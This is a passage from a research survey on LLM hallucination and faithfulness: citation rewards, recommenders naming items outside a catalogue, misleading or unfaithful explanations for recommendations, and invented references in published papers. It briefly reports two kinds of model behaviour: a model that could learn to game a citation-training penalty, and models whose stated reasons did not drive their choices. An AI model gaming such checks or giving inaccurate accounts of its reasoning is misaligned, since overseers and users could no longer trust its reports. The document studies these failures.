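The reward also falls if another page repeats the fact, even when the model did read the cited one. Any test that removes a source has this weakness, which matters for web search because many pages say the same thing.

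Training with this reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's combined score for citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o graded whether the cited text supported each statement, so the gain shows that the citations supported the statements better. Running the planting test before and after training would show whether the citations had also become more faithful.

Tan and colleagues instead reward the model when its answer becomes less likely without the most important supporting document. In their combined version, a wrong answer gets no reward, because a model can faithfully copy an error. They trained two Qwen3 models, the larger with 30 billion parameters. The reward on its own raised accuracy by more than 3 points on a test that stops models from answering from memory. The reward makes answers depend more on documents but does not check whether the citation names the right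 one.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) similarly used a reward to raise the agreement between what a search agent retrieved and what it wrote in its reasoning from 0.73 to 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. Khan and Bhuyan point out that an agent can reason faithfully from what it found and still cite the wrong passage.

The most direct method comes from *Did the Model Use That?*. The researchers gave a model questions along with information such as user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and other models' answers. The model answered each question and stated what it had relied on. The researchers then reran the question without the supplied information, corrected the model's statement to match the result, and trained the model on the corrected version.

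They score the statements by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential pieces of information that the model credits and the share of uninfluential ones that it leaves uncredited. Guessing scores 0.50. For user suggestions, training raised the scores of four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On longer passages that argued for a wrong answer, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84. Before training, it often credited passages that had not affected its answer, which is the same error as an unfaithful citation.

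The training has to cover many kinds of source. Training the same model on user suggestions alone lowered its score on search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to credit the user or nobody. The questions also had single short answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a long report with dozens of citations.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would save the cost of human graders or an LLM judge. But the model might learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage and otherwise cite as before. Developers who try it should plant the words in varied places and check the result with a different test, such as removing the cited page.

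## Recommended items that do not exist

Models can invent products and places much as they invent references. When models recommend from memory, from under 1% to about 90% of their suggestions fall outside the catalogue, depending mainly on the catalogue. Confining a model's output to the catalogue brings the share close to zero. An out-of-catalogue item may still exist elsewhere, but few studies check whether it does.

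### Films, local businesses and toys

The most careful measurement comes from *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, an August 2026 study by Srijith Ravikumar. The study gave four models the 30 most recent items in a user's history and asked each to recommend ten more, without a list to choose from. It ran the models on 8 and 9 May 2026, with about 300 users for each of three public catalogues: MovieLens (62,423 films), Yelp (150,346 local businesses) and Amazon toys and games (890,874 products). Each out-of-catalogue rate below covers 2,947 to 3,000 recommendations.

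| Model | Films | Local businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Ravikumar suggests that models have memorized film titles, which appear many times in training text, but make up many toys because most toy titles rarely appear outside shop pages. This is a hypothesis, since the study did not measure how often any title appears in training text.

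One result gives it some support. The study held back one item from each user's history. When that item was a popular toy, 52.1% of Mistral's suggestions were in the catalogue, compared with 28.2% when it was a less popular toy. However, the overall average implies that only about 6% of users, fewer than 20 people, were in the less popular group.

Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because rates of out-of-catalogue recommendations also differ widely between catalogues of similar items. *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 2024 version of GPT-4o on Amazon data from 10,000 users. The model's film and television suggestions were outside the catalogue 61.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% to 2.7% for MovieLens. For toys, the rate was 89.6%.

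The studies used different models, different catalogues and probably different matching rules. The Amazon film catalogue had 34,452 items, about half as many as MovieLens, and the toy catalogue had 49,985, about an eighteenth of the number in Ravikumar's. A real toy is much more likely to be missing from the smaller toy catalogue. Neither study shows how many of the missing toys exist somewhere else.

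### How the matching rule changes the rate

As with references, checking whether a suggestion is in the catalogue requires a rule for matching titles that differ slightly. To test the available rules, one annotator compared 201 recommendations with up to eight similar catalogue entries each and marked any that referred to the same item. Exact matching found only 49.6% of the items the annotator confirmed.

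A common looser rule, token-set, gives a perfect score whenever one title contains all the words of the other. If a catalogue entry is cut short to "Wooden Train", an invented "Wooden Train Set with Singing Bridge" would count as a match. The stricter token-sort rule accounts for title length, but it misses real items with alternative titles, such as "Se7en", which MovieLens lists as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)".

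Ravikumar weighted the 201 judgments to represent the larger set of recommendations from which they came. The published figures imply these out-of-catalogue rates for identical outputs:

| Method | Out-of-catalogue rate |
|---|---|
| Human annotator | 21.1% |
| LLM judge | 23.6% |
| Token-set rule | 11.0% |
| Token-sort rule | 41.2% |

The gap was much wider for toys when the token-set rule searched the entire catalogue, which is how researchers normally use it. The rule matched 93.8% of the sampled toys to catalogue entries, while the annotator matched 48.9%. The catalogue has nearly 900,000 entries, so the rule has many chances to match an invented title to a short real one whose words all appear in it.

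Researchers often choose a matching rule by its F1 score, which combines the share of its matches that are correct with the share of true matches it finds, but this score would not have revealed the problem. On this sample, a useless rule that counts every item as in the catalogue scores 0.78, above token-sort at 0.76, although it would always give a hallucination rate of zero.

The study's main results use the LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose among the same eight entries. It made 24 errors on the 201 items: 8 false matches, which partly offset 16 missed ones. The errors were concentrated in toys, where it was wrong on about 22% of items. Estimates based on the human labels are 51.1% for toys (range 41.5% to 60.7%), 11.0% for businesses (8.4% to 17.0%) and 1.2% for films (0.6% to 7.2%).

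The four models average 19.4% for businesses in the first table, which is above that range, so those rates are probably too high. The difference between films and toys is too large for the judge's errors to explain. The human labels are also imperfect, because they come from one person, who could see the judge's verdict while labelling.

### Why confidence scores did not help

The models also rated their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. A service could use these ratings to drop doubtful items, but only if out-of-catalogue items tend to get lower ratings. In this study, the ratings were almost no help in telling which items were in the catalogue. Average confidence was between 67 and 86 for every combination of model and catalogue, while the share of suggestions in the catalogue ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were underconfident about films, and all four were overconfident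 about toys by 24 to 43 percentage points.

Ravikumar then tried dropping items below a confidence threshold, using data from 100 other users per catalogue to choose thresholds meant to keep 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of the in-catalogue items. Across the 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold, the out-of-catalogue rate fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, and the median change was 0.02 points. In 18 combinations, the rate rose slightly.

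Dropping the lowest-rated recommendations does not reduce the share outside the catalogue if ratings are unrelated to whether an item is in it. For example, if 50 of 100 recommended toys are outside the catalogue, dropping the ten lowest-rated toys removes about five from each group. That leaves about 45 of 90 outside the catalogue, which is still 50%.

According to Ravikumar, the ratings were probably uninformative because the models rated how good each suggestion was rather than whether the catalogue contained it. A model that has never seen the catalogue also cannot identify which real toys are missing from it, even if it can perfectly distinguish real toys from invented ones.

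Changing the prompt worked better than dropping items. When the prompt explicitly tied the Yelp task to the catalogue, Llama's out-of-catalogue rate fell from 12.9% to 1.5% and Claude's from 14.4% to 8.9%. But the ratings did not clearly become more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 67 to 53 even though more of its suggestions were in the catalogue. The test covered only two models and one catalogue, so it is unclear whether the same prompt would help with toys.

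### Item numbers and item codes

*SRBench* (Li, Qian and colleagues, April 2026) found much lower rates. Eight language models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4, recommended films, beauty products and Yelp businesses based on either a user's long history or their last five items. In 36 of the 48 combinations of model, item type and history length, fewer than 1% of the suggestions were invalid.

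The task was far easier, however. The models had to output item numbers, and the prompt specified whole numbers between 1 and the size of the catalogue. Almost any number in that range is a valid item. With long histories, only 0.02% of Llama 2's film suggestions were invalid. Its five suggestions included the film the user watched next just 0.37% of the time, while picking five of the 1,682 films at random would succeed about 0.30% of the time. The low invalid rate therefore shows that the model can stay within a numerical range, but it is not evidence that the model has learned what the catalogue contains.

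The highest rate was 17.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4 on Yelp. *SRBench* attributes this to short histories in its discussion, but its results table lists the figure under long histories. With five items of history, the rate was 0.06%.

A low rate of nonexistent items is more meaningful when most possible outputs are invalid. *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) tested TIGER and MARIUS, two specialized recommenders trained on review histories, not general language models. Both produce a four-part code for each item. Each part has 256 possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion codes. For a catalogue of 114,625 pet products, a random code would be valid about 0.003% of the time.

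Even without restrictions on their output, the trained models rarely produced an invalid code. For pet products, 261 of TIGER's 5,948,000 predictions were invalid, compared with 14 of MARIUS's. The worst result was TIGER's on films and television, where 895 of 1,239,600 predictions (0.07%) were invalid. These models had learned which codes belong to the catalogue because the training data contained little else.

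### Keeping the model inside a catalogue

A simple safeguard is to have a search engine or traditional recommender select a candidate list of, say, 50 items for the model to choose from. The model can still write a title that is not on the list, so a service should have it return item numbers and reject any number not on the list. However, the model cannot recommend a good item that the search engine or recommender missed.

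Checking free-text titles afterwards is riskier because the check depends on a matching rule. The token-set rule accepted 27 of the 41 toys for which the annotator found no match, even when it compared each toy with only eight entries. A service that used this rule as a filter would let most of the errors through.

Constrained decoding prevents invalid titles while the model is writing. Liao and colleagues implement it in four steps:

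1. A program arranges all the catalogue's titles in a tree, in which titles that begin the same way share a branch.
2. When the model is about to name an item, it writes a special marker.
3. From then on, the program blocks every token that would not continue a title in the tree.
4. When the title is complete, the model writes a second marker and returns to ordinary text.

Suppose the only titles beginning with "Wooden Train" are "Wooden Train Set" and "Wooden Train Bridge". After "Wooden Train", the model can write only "Set" or "Bridge", so it cannot invent a "Wooden Train Tunnel". The program also blocks titles that the model has already recommended in the same answer.

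Liao and colleagues measured the share of Llama 3 8B's top ten suggestions that were outside the catalogue, both for the model as released and after further training on recommendations. The table gives their results.

| Catalogue | As released | As released, constrained | Further trained | Further trained, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam video games | 15.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Films and television | 52.5% | 11.9% | 17.5% | 0% |
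| Toys | 91.0% | 4.2% | 35.9% | 0% |

The untrained version still made some errors, probably because the constraint takes effect only once the model writes the marker. In a separate test with longer conversations, the untrained model, when asked for ten items, wrote exactly ten markers in only 40% to 72% of cases, depending on the catalogue. The trained version did so every time.

The constraint also made the trained model's recommendations more accurate. Its ten suggestions included the toy that the user chose next for 5.8% of users, up from 4.0% without the constraint. Part of the gain probably came from eliminating duplicates, which made up about a third of the unconstrained toy suggestions. The constrained model generated only about 8% fewer tokens per second for toys, and enlarging the catalogue from 10,000 items to a million barely changed the running time.

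Retrieval is another way to guarantee a valid item. Liao and colleagues tested a version that converts the model's internal state at the marker into a list of numbers, finds the catalogue item with the most similar numbers, and inserts its title. The out-of-catalogue rate was again zero, but the user's next toy appeared in the top ten for only 6.0% of users, compared with 6.6% for the full constrained system and 7.1% for one that used item codes. Retrieval is also less suitable for an assistant that has to do more than recommend, because training for it on toys lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 78% to 34%, while the constrained system scored 77%.

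None of these methods ensures that the item suits the user or that the model describes it correctly.

### Shopping and travel assistants

General assistants such as ChatGPT recommend from the whole web, so there is no fixed catalogue to check their recommendations against. Recent tests of these assistants mostly measure other problems, and none of the tests below gives a rate for invented products or places.

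In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each, in September 2026. They examined how the products vary, which sources appear, and whether developer versions match the public ones. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. If ChatGPT invented a product, it would therefore often present it as a personal choice, which could make the product more convincing.

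Facts about products are hard to check even when good records exist. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, examined 3,129 answers from seven models to people who needed a car with a particular transmission or drive system. Using official fuel-economy records and manufacturers' specifications, they confirmed that 356 answers met the requirement and 34 did not. The other 2,739 (88%) could not be confirmed either way, often because they did not identify the exact version of the car. A check for nonexistent products would face the same difficulty, since a vague name may or may not refer to a real product.

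Two company studies report high error rates, but for different kinds of errors. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) describes a test by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. The startup asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each, and found repeatable factual conflicts about details such as prices and specifications on 86% of the questions. Product.ai has an interest in showing that such claims need checking.

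The other test, by the company Podqi, covered about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some impersonated real retailers, and others sold knockoffs. Because these sites exist, checking only that a link works would not catch them.

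*RecRM-Bench* (2026) labels 3,066 cases (33%) in its database of recommender outputs as containing a hallucinated item. The database is for training models that score recommendations, so its mix of good and bad examples need not match what users see.

The evidence here for travel is a single anecdote, which shows that the error can happen but not how often. *Bad travel advice from AI* (2026), a promotional article that relays a BBC report, describes two tourists in Peru who had paid $160 and were about to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". A local guide told them no such place exists.

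A useful test would be to collect the products and places that assistants name in answer to ordinary requests and have people look up a random sample. Two benchmarks cover part of this. *ShoppingComp* (2025) compares assistants' suggestions with human-verified lists of real products, although a suggestion missing from such a list could still be real. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) has a model judge each product from the page the assistant links to. Graders could also judge separately whether the product exists, and search more widely before deciding that it does not. Assistants that search the web probably invent fewer products than models working from memory, since they can copy names from shop pages, but the toy results are a poor guide to the size of the difference.

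## Wrong or misleading reasons for recommendations

A language model can recommend a real item that suits the user but give a wrong reason for it. Researchers have checked whether evidence supports these reasons, whether they fit the user's tastes, and whether the model actually chose the item because of them. Errors were frequent in all three kinds of test, but many of the tests used small or old models.

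### Reasons without supporting evidence

*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tested six models that write reasons for recommending Amazon products. It compared each explanation with the customer's review of the same product.

Llama 3 8B first extracted the individual opinions from each review. For example, one customer wrote that a sweater ran true to size, that its material felt cheap and that its design was really cute. The procedure keeps these three opinions. The customer also mentioned buying the sweater as a gift for a sister, which the procedure discards as irrelevant.

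Suppose a model recommends the sweater because "the design is cute, it is warm and it washes well". The review supports one of these three statements, so precision is 33%. Recall here means the share of the review's opinions that the explanation covers, which is also 33%.

The table gives the average precision for each model, as graded by Llama 3.1 8B on 22,441 to 42,675 test cases per category.

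| Model | Toys | Clothes | Beauty | Sports | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4% | 21% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| Att2Seq | 23% | 27% | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| CER | 19% | 22% | 23% | 23% | 26% |
| PETER | 18% | 24% | 23% | 24% | 22% |
| PEPLER | 16% | 24% | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| XRec | 23% | 30% | 28% | 33% | 32% |

The exact range is 4.38% to 32.88%, and recall was between 0.27% and 29.86%. Yet the same models scored 0.81 to 0.90 out of 1 on BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. An explanation can score well on similarity while getting the facts wrong, because a sentence like "the material feels soft" closely resembles "the material feels cheap". BERTScore also tends to be high for almost any two English texts on the same subject.

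The low precision does not mean most of the statements were false. The sweater may well be warm, and the customer may just not have mentioned it. The models also wrote their explanations without seeing the review, so the scores partly reflect how hard it is to predict what a customer will say. Checking each statement against all the reviews of a product would help separate false statements from ones that a single customer left out.

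A second check suggests that some of the errors are real. Kabongo and Guigue used another program to estimate whether each statement followed from the review's opinions or contradicted them. For XRec, contradiction outweighed support on average in four of the five categories. But the two checks ranked the models very differently. In clothes, beauty, sports and phones, XRec had the highest precision in Llama's check and the lowest in the other program's. Overall scores were low in both checks, but the study doesn't reliably show which model is best. XRec, the newest of the six, uses Llama 2 7B, so the results are also little evidence about current assistants.

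### Good ratings for inaccurate explanations

Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, used a program to check the claims in explanations against the item's records instead of one person's review. Separately, twelve experts rated recommendations of films, books and restaurants across 847 scenarios. One of their ratings, from 1 to 5, measured how well the explanation reflected the grounds for the recommendation without inventing anything.

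| System | Experts' rating | Claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.02 | 81.7% |
| Older recommender with template explanations | 3.78 | 97.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 3.58 | 76.2% |
| P5 | 3.45 | 84.3% |

The experts rated GPT-4 highest, but it came third on accuracy. The template explanations were almost free of errors, but they were generic and impersonal, which may be why the experts rated them lower. Expert ratings are therefore not a reliable way to judge whether an explanation is accurate.

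It is unclear whether GPT-4's error rate of 18.3% is a share of explanations or of claims. Mehta describes it as the share of explanations with a factual error, but his formula divides confirmed claims by all claims. If 18.3% of claims were wrong and each explanation made five independent claims, about 64% of explanations would contain an error. The formula also seems to count unverifiable claims, such as "a moving story", as errors, which would make the rate too high.

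### Reasons that don't fit the user

*Beyond Factual Correctness* gives the example of a person who watches light, comforting films. A system recommends a prison drama with themes of hope and redemption, which this person might enjoy. But the system's stated reason is the film's realistic depiction of suffering, which the person has always avoided in films.

To measure this error, the March 2026 study extracts the features that each explanation mentions, such as the plot or the special effects. A feature counts as a misfit if the user has not praised it in past reviews and it is too unlike the features the user has praised. To measure similarity, a program converts each feature into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares that list with the average for the praised features. A feature is too unlike them if the similarity is 0.4 or lower, where 1 is a perfect match. The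 misfit rate is the share of an explanation's features that are misfits, averaged across explanations, so an explanation with one misfit among four features contributes 25%.

The researchers compared their own system, PURE, with six existing ones, running all seven on Llama 3.1 8B. PURE searches a database of facts for links between the recommended item and items in the user's history. It favours links that are specific and close to the user's interests, and gives the model the best five.

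| System | False features: books | Films and TV | Yelp | Misfit features: books | Films and TV | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the six existing systems | 11–45% | 10–39% | 19–55% | 42–58% | 32–51% | 36–68% |
| G-Refer (one of the six) | 11.2% | 9.5% | 18.6% | 45.5% | 31.5% | 55.2% |
| PURE without selection of links | 11.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 38.5% | 32.2% | 29.5% |
| PURE | 9.8% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 16.8% | 14.5% | 12.1% |

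G-Refer had the fewest false features of the existing systems but still had many misfits, which are true features that don't match the user's interests. A fact-check alone would therefore miss most of its errors. For example, it recommended *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine* to a reader of *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* because the book captures the pressure of office culture, but the reader's review praised its treatment of loneliness, awkward humour and gradual healing.

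The last two rows are the fairest comparison of before and after the fix because they come from the same system. Selecting the links cut the misfit rate by more than half in all three datasets.

Checks on whether an explanation fits a user's tastes are weak because nobody can observe those tastes directly. A person who has never mentioned soundtracks in a review may love them. The average of a reader's tastes can also mislead, since the average for someone who loves both cookery books and war histories may resemble neither. A program that compares meanings can also rate opposites such as "fast-paced" and "slow-paced" as similar, so it probably misses some explanations that don't fit the user.

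Part of PURE's advantage also comes from how the explanations are scored, because PURE selects facts close to the user's interests and the score measures much the same thing. Three annotators still mostly agreed with the score when they compared 450 pairs of explanations, each with one from PURE and one from G-Refer, and chose the one that better matched the user's preferences. Their majority choice matched the score's in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that PURE's explanations fit better than G-Refer's, but it doesn't show that the misfit rates are accurate.

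### Opposite reasons from the same history

A reason can be true and fit the user but still be weak evidence that the recommendation is good. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, gave a model the viewing histories of Netflix users and rows of titles from their homepages. They asked it to explain both why the user would play something from the row and why the user would skip the row. They discarded every pair in which either explanation contained invented facts, which left 960 of 1,246 pairs (77%). In each remaining pair, one of the explanations used accurate evidence to argue for the wrong outcome.

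In one case, a user skipped the romantic and comic films on offer. The language model generated arguments both that the user would play them, because recent viewing had been light-hearted, and that the user would skip them, because the longer history showed a taste for intense, emotional stories.

The 77% shows how easily a model can find a fitting reason for either conclusion. It is not an error rate for recommendations, because the researchers asked for both arguments.

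### Reasons that did not drive the choice

As with unfaithful citations, readers can't tell from an explanation alone whether it matches what drove the choice. In September 2026, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested this in *Necessary or Sufficient?* by changing the information they gave the model. They wrote profiles of 100 invented clients, each with 18 features such as age, financial goals and net worth. Each model picked one of 13 financial advisors for each client and ranked the three features that it said had influenced it most.

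The researchers then gave every feature two scores:

necessity = runs in which changing the feature changes the advisor / all valid runs

sufficiency = runs in which the feature alone leads to the same advisor / all valid runs

To measure necessity, they replaced the feature with the most different value available, for example by moving a client from the youngest age group to the oldest. To measure sufficiency, they kept the feature and marked the other 17 as unknown. They ran each test three times. If changing a client's age led to a different advisor in two of the three runs, the necessity of age would be 0.67.

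The order in which the models listed their three features agreed only weakly with these scores. The average rank correlation was 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency, where 1 is perfect agreement and a random order would average zero. At least one unnamed feature scored higher than the lowest-scoring named one in 57.6% of responses for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency.

The last two figures make the explanations look worse than they are, because they compare the strongest of 15 unnamed features with the weakest of three named ones. With so many candidates and only three runs for each, an unnamed feature may score higher partly by luck. The averages are more informative: mean necessity was 0.73 for the first feature a model named, 0.48 for the third, and 0.70 for the strongest unnamed feature. A typical explanation therefore named an important feature but may have omitted another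 that was about as important.

The models were much better at naming the features that matter in general. Across the 18 features, those they named more often tended to have higher average necessity (rank correlation 0.90). A model could achieve this by giving nearly every client the same list, such as goals, age and assets. Scoring each client's explanation against another client's results would show how much of the agreement comes from such generic answers.

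### Effects of reasoning and limits of the test

Four of the study's eight models are the same model, GPT-5.4, at different levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the rank correlations and how often GPT-5.4 left out a feature with higher sufficiency than one it named.

| Reasoning effort | Stronger feature left out | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
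| None | 76% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Low | 60% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 48% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| High | 40% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

More reasoning helped the model choose which features to name. A little reasoning also helped it order them, but further reasoning didn't consistently improve the order. Other models may behave differently. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 ordered its three features better than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it left out stronger features more often.

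Changing one feature at a time can miss the effect of features that support the same recommendation. Suppose a client's net worth and investible assets are each enough to make the model recommend the same advisor. Changing only one would leave the recommendation the same, so neither would look necessary even though the client's wealth drove the choice. The sufficiency test uses a profile with 17 unknown entries, which is unlike anything the model would normally receive. The clients were also invented, with values drawn from fixed lists, so the results may not hold for real clients.

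The prompt gave the models help that ordinary users don't give, telling them to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different and whether the feature alone would determine it. Even with a fixed list of feature names to choose from, the models changed about 24% of the entries in their explanations when the researchers repeated the same request.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) similarly compared the information that most affected a model's answers to questions with the information its explanations mentioned. It also found plausible explanations that did not match what had affected the answer.

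### Popularity as a hidden reason

A model may recommend a famous film because the title appears often in its training text, but then explain the choice by the user's taste. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, argue that such explanations are only justifications after the fact. Consistent with this concern, Mehta found that GPT-4's recommendations favoured items with a large online presence and covered 12.4% of the catalogue, compared with 31.5% for the older recommender. But this does not show that popularity drove any particular recommendation, since popular items also suit many people.

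Li and colleagues try to solve the problem by giving the model short descriptions of the user's tastes before it recommends anything. A separate program estimates how much of each description's score comes from popularity alone and subtracts that part. The system then shows the descriptions to the user as the explanation for its recommendation.

Replacing the descriptions with random ones lowered GPT-3.5's ranking score for films from 0.347 to 0.195, about the same as with no descriptions (0.200), so the descriptions did influence the recommendations. However, the experiment replaced all of them at once, so any single description shown to a user may have had no effect.

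### Making the reason part of the choice

Training often rewards a model for the item it recommends but not for the reasoning that precedes the recommendation (*Verifiable Reasoning for LLM-based Generative Recommendation*, 2026), which gives the model little incentive to state accurate reasons. In *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which the model first reads the user's history and writes one or more short claims about the user's preferences, each linked to past purchases and any reviews of them. The model then bases its recommendation only on the claims and the linked purchases and reviews.

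Their example is a user who gave some headphones five stars for comfort, criticized the battery life of some earbuds, and praised a headset's microphone. The model claims that the user values comfort, cites the headphone review, and recommends a comfortable headset. Two checks test this chain:

1. Hiding the headphone review should make the model less likely to write the comfort claim than hiding the microphone review does.
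2. Deleting the comfort claim should reduce the recommended headset's lead over other products.

The second check is necessary because the model can still read the headphone review when it makes the recommendation, and might ignore the claim. Hou and colleagues trained the model to pass both checks, and this did not make its recommendations less accurate. The next product a grocery shopper chose appeared in the system's top ten for 6.6% of users, compared with 6.1% when the model recommended directly from the full history.

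But in training, the second check uses the product the user chose next, and across the three datasets that product ranked in the top ten for only 4% to 7% of users. So a claim could pass by helping a product the user never sees, without affecting the one the system recommends. In a deployed system, a better test would be to delete the claim and see how that affects the recommended product.

### Reasons too long to state

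An accurate reason may also be too complicated to fit in a sentence. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) studied a film recommender with no language model. They used seven methods to find a set of films whose removal from a user's history would push the top recommendation out of the top five. These sets contained 10 to 21 films on average, depending on the method. Removing fewer than three films was enough in at most 7% of the successful cases. An accurate "because you watched" label would therefore usually have to list many films.

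The researchers had three small language models summarize each set in a short phrase. After further training, the models wrote summaries that matched 32% to 52% of the films that had mattered. One summary, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", got full marks for its language, but by the study's own scores it matched 25% of the films that had mattered and 45% of those that had not. The models received only genres and release years, so better information might improve the summaries.

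### Reasons for search rankings

There is very little evidence on whether models give accurate reasons for ranking one search result above another. One obstacle is that researchers often tell the model not to give reasons. The ranking prompts in *QReason* (2026) and *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) both instruct the model to give the order of the results and not to explain it.

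*LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (2025) asked models to explain ranked lists of films. Five people each reviewed 20 samples from each of two models and rated the explanations for clarity and persuasiveness, but a false explanation could easily score well on both.

Older methods extract passages from a page instead of writing reasons. *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (2021) selects sentences from a page, then ranks the page on those sentences. This guarantees that the ranking used the sentences shown to the reader, but it doesn't explain why those sentences led to a high rank. *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers* (2024) measures how consistent such extracts are. Neither method tests reasons that a language model wrote. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes one way of explaining model-based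 rankings as a promising direction.

A version of the advisor test would be easy to run on search results. If a model says it ranked a page first because the page is recent, a researcher could change the page's date and ask for the ranking again.

### Reasons that contradict the recommendation

These studies also don't report how often an explanation contradicts its own recommendation. Developers have known about such contradictions for some time. CER, one of the six models that Kabongo and Guigue tested, adapts an earlier model to make its explanations agree with its predicted ratings.

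Li and colleagues come closest to measuring how often explanations conflict with the recommended item. Human graders scored each explanation −1 if it conflicted with the item, 0 if it partly agreed and 1 if it fully agreed. For GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt, the scores for films averaged 0.32 on a sample of 50 cases. The study publishes only averages, so the share of conflicting explanations could be anywhere from 0% (with 32% full and 68% partial agreement) to 34% (with 66% full agreement).

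Scores also depend on the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same system an average of 0.72 for films on the full test set, though its averages for music and books were close to those from human graders.

Contradictions should be easier to count than most other errors in explanations, because the evidence is all in the conversation. Researchers could collect requests with a firm condition, such as "no horror", and have people mark every answer in which the item or the reason breaks that condition. They would not need to estimate the user's tastes or find out why the model chose the item.

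## Invented references in published research

An invented reference reaches publication only if the authors, and then the reviewers and editors at the journal or conference, fail to catch it. Rates of invented references are much lower in published papers than in tests of models without web access.

### The rise since 2023

The broadest evidence comes from the audit that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026. It covers 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and humanities) and PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical papers.

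The audit estimates how many references are invented without deciding whether any particular one is. The share of references that matched no index stayed fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Since some real works always go unmatched, Zhao and colleagues count only the excess over the earlier level:

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs

If 1.0% of references went unmatched before LLMs and 1.4% do now, an estimated 0.4% are invented. Subtracting the earlier rate removes most of the false alarms in simpler counts, provided nothing else has changed how often real references go unmatched.

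| Collection | Invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The SSRN rate is probably the least certain because, together with the monthly number, it implies only about 40,000 references for August, roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly average.

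Several findings suggest that LLMs caused much of the rise. On arXiv, the rates were higher in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing (r = 0.44), and in individual papers with those signs. This evidence is not conclusive, because fields that adopted LLMs early, such as computer science, may also cite more blog posts and very new preprints, which are hard to match. Zhao and colleagues used a model to remove non-academic sources, but it may have missed some. They consider their estimates a lower bound because their matching allows small errors in titles. It also ignores authors, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match.

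Less experienced researchers were more likely to cite works that do not exist. Last authors on affected papers had fewer earlier publications than last authors on similar papers, by 62% on arXiv and 27% in PubMed Central. A newcomer to a field is less likely to notice that a plausible title is unfamiliar.

### Moderation and peer review

Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in the rejected manuscripts were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators reject only a minority of submissions, and 78.8% of the invented references were in manuscripts they accepted. Since arXiv does not check reference lists systematically, moderators probably rejected many of the manuscripts for other faults.

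Journals also missed most invented references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure may be somewhat too high because some unmatched references are real works that the indexes lack, and journals have no reason to remove those.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a report in *Nature*, quotes the head of Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. He said that the software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch many of them. One journal editor, Alison Johnston, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references.

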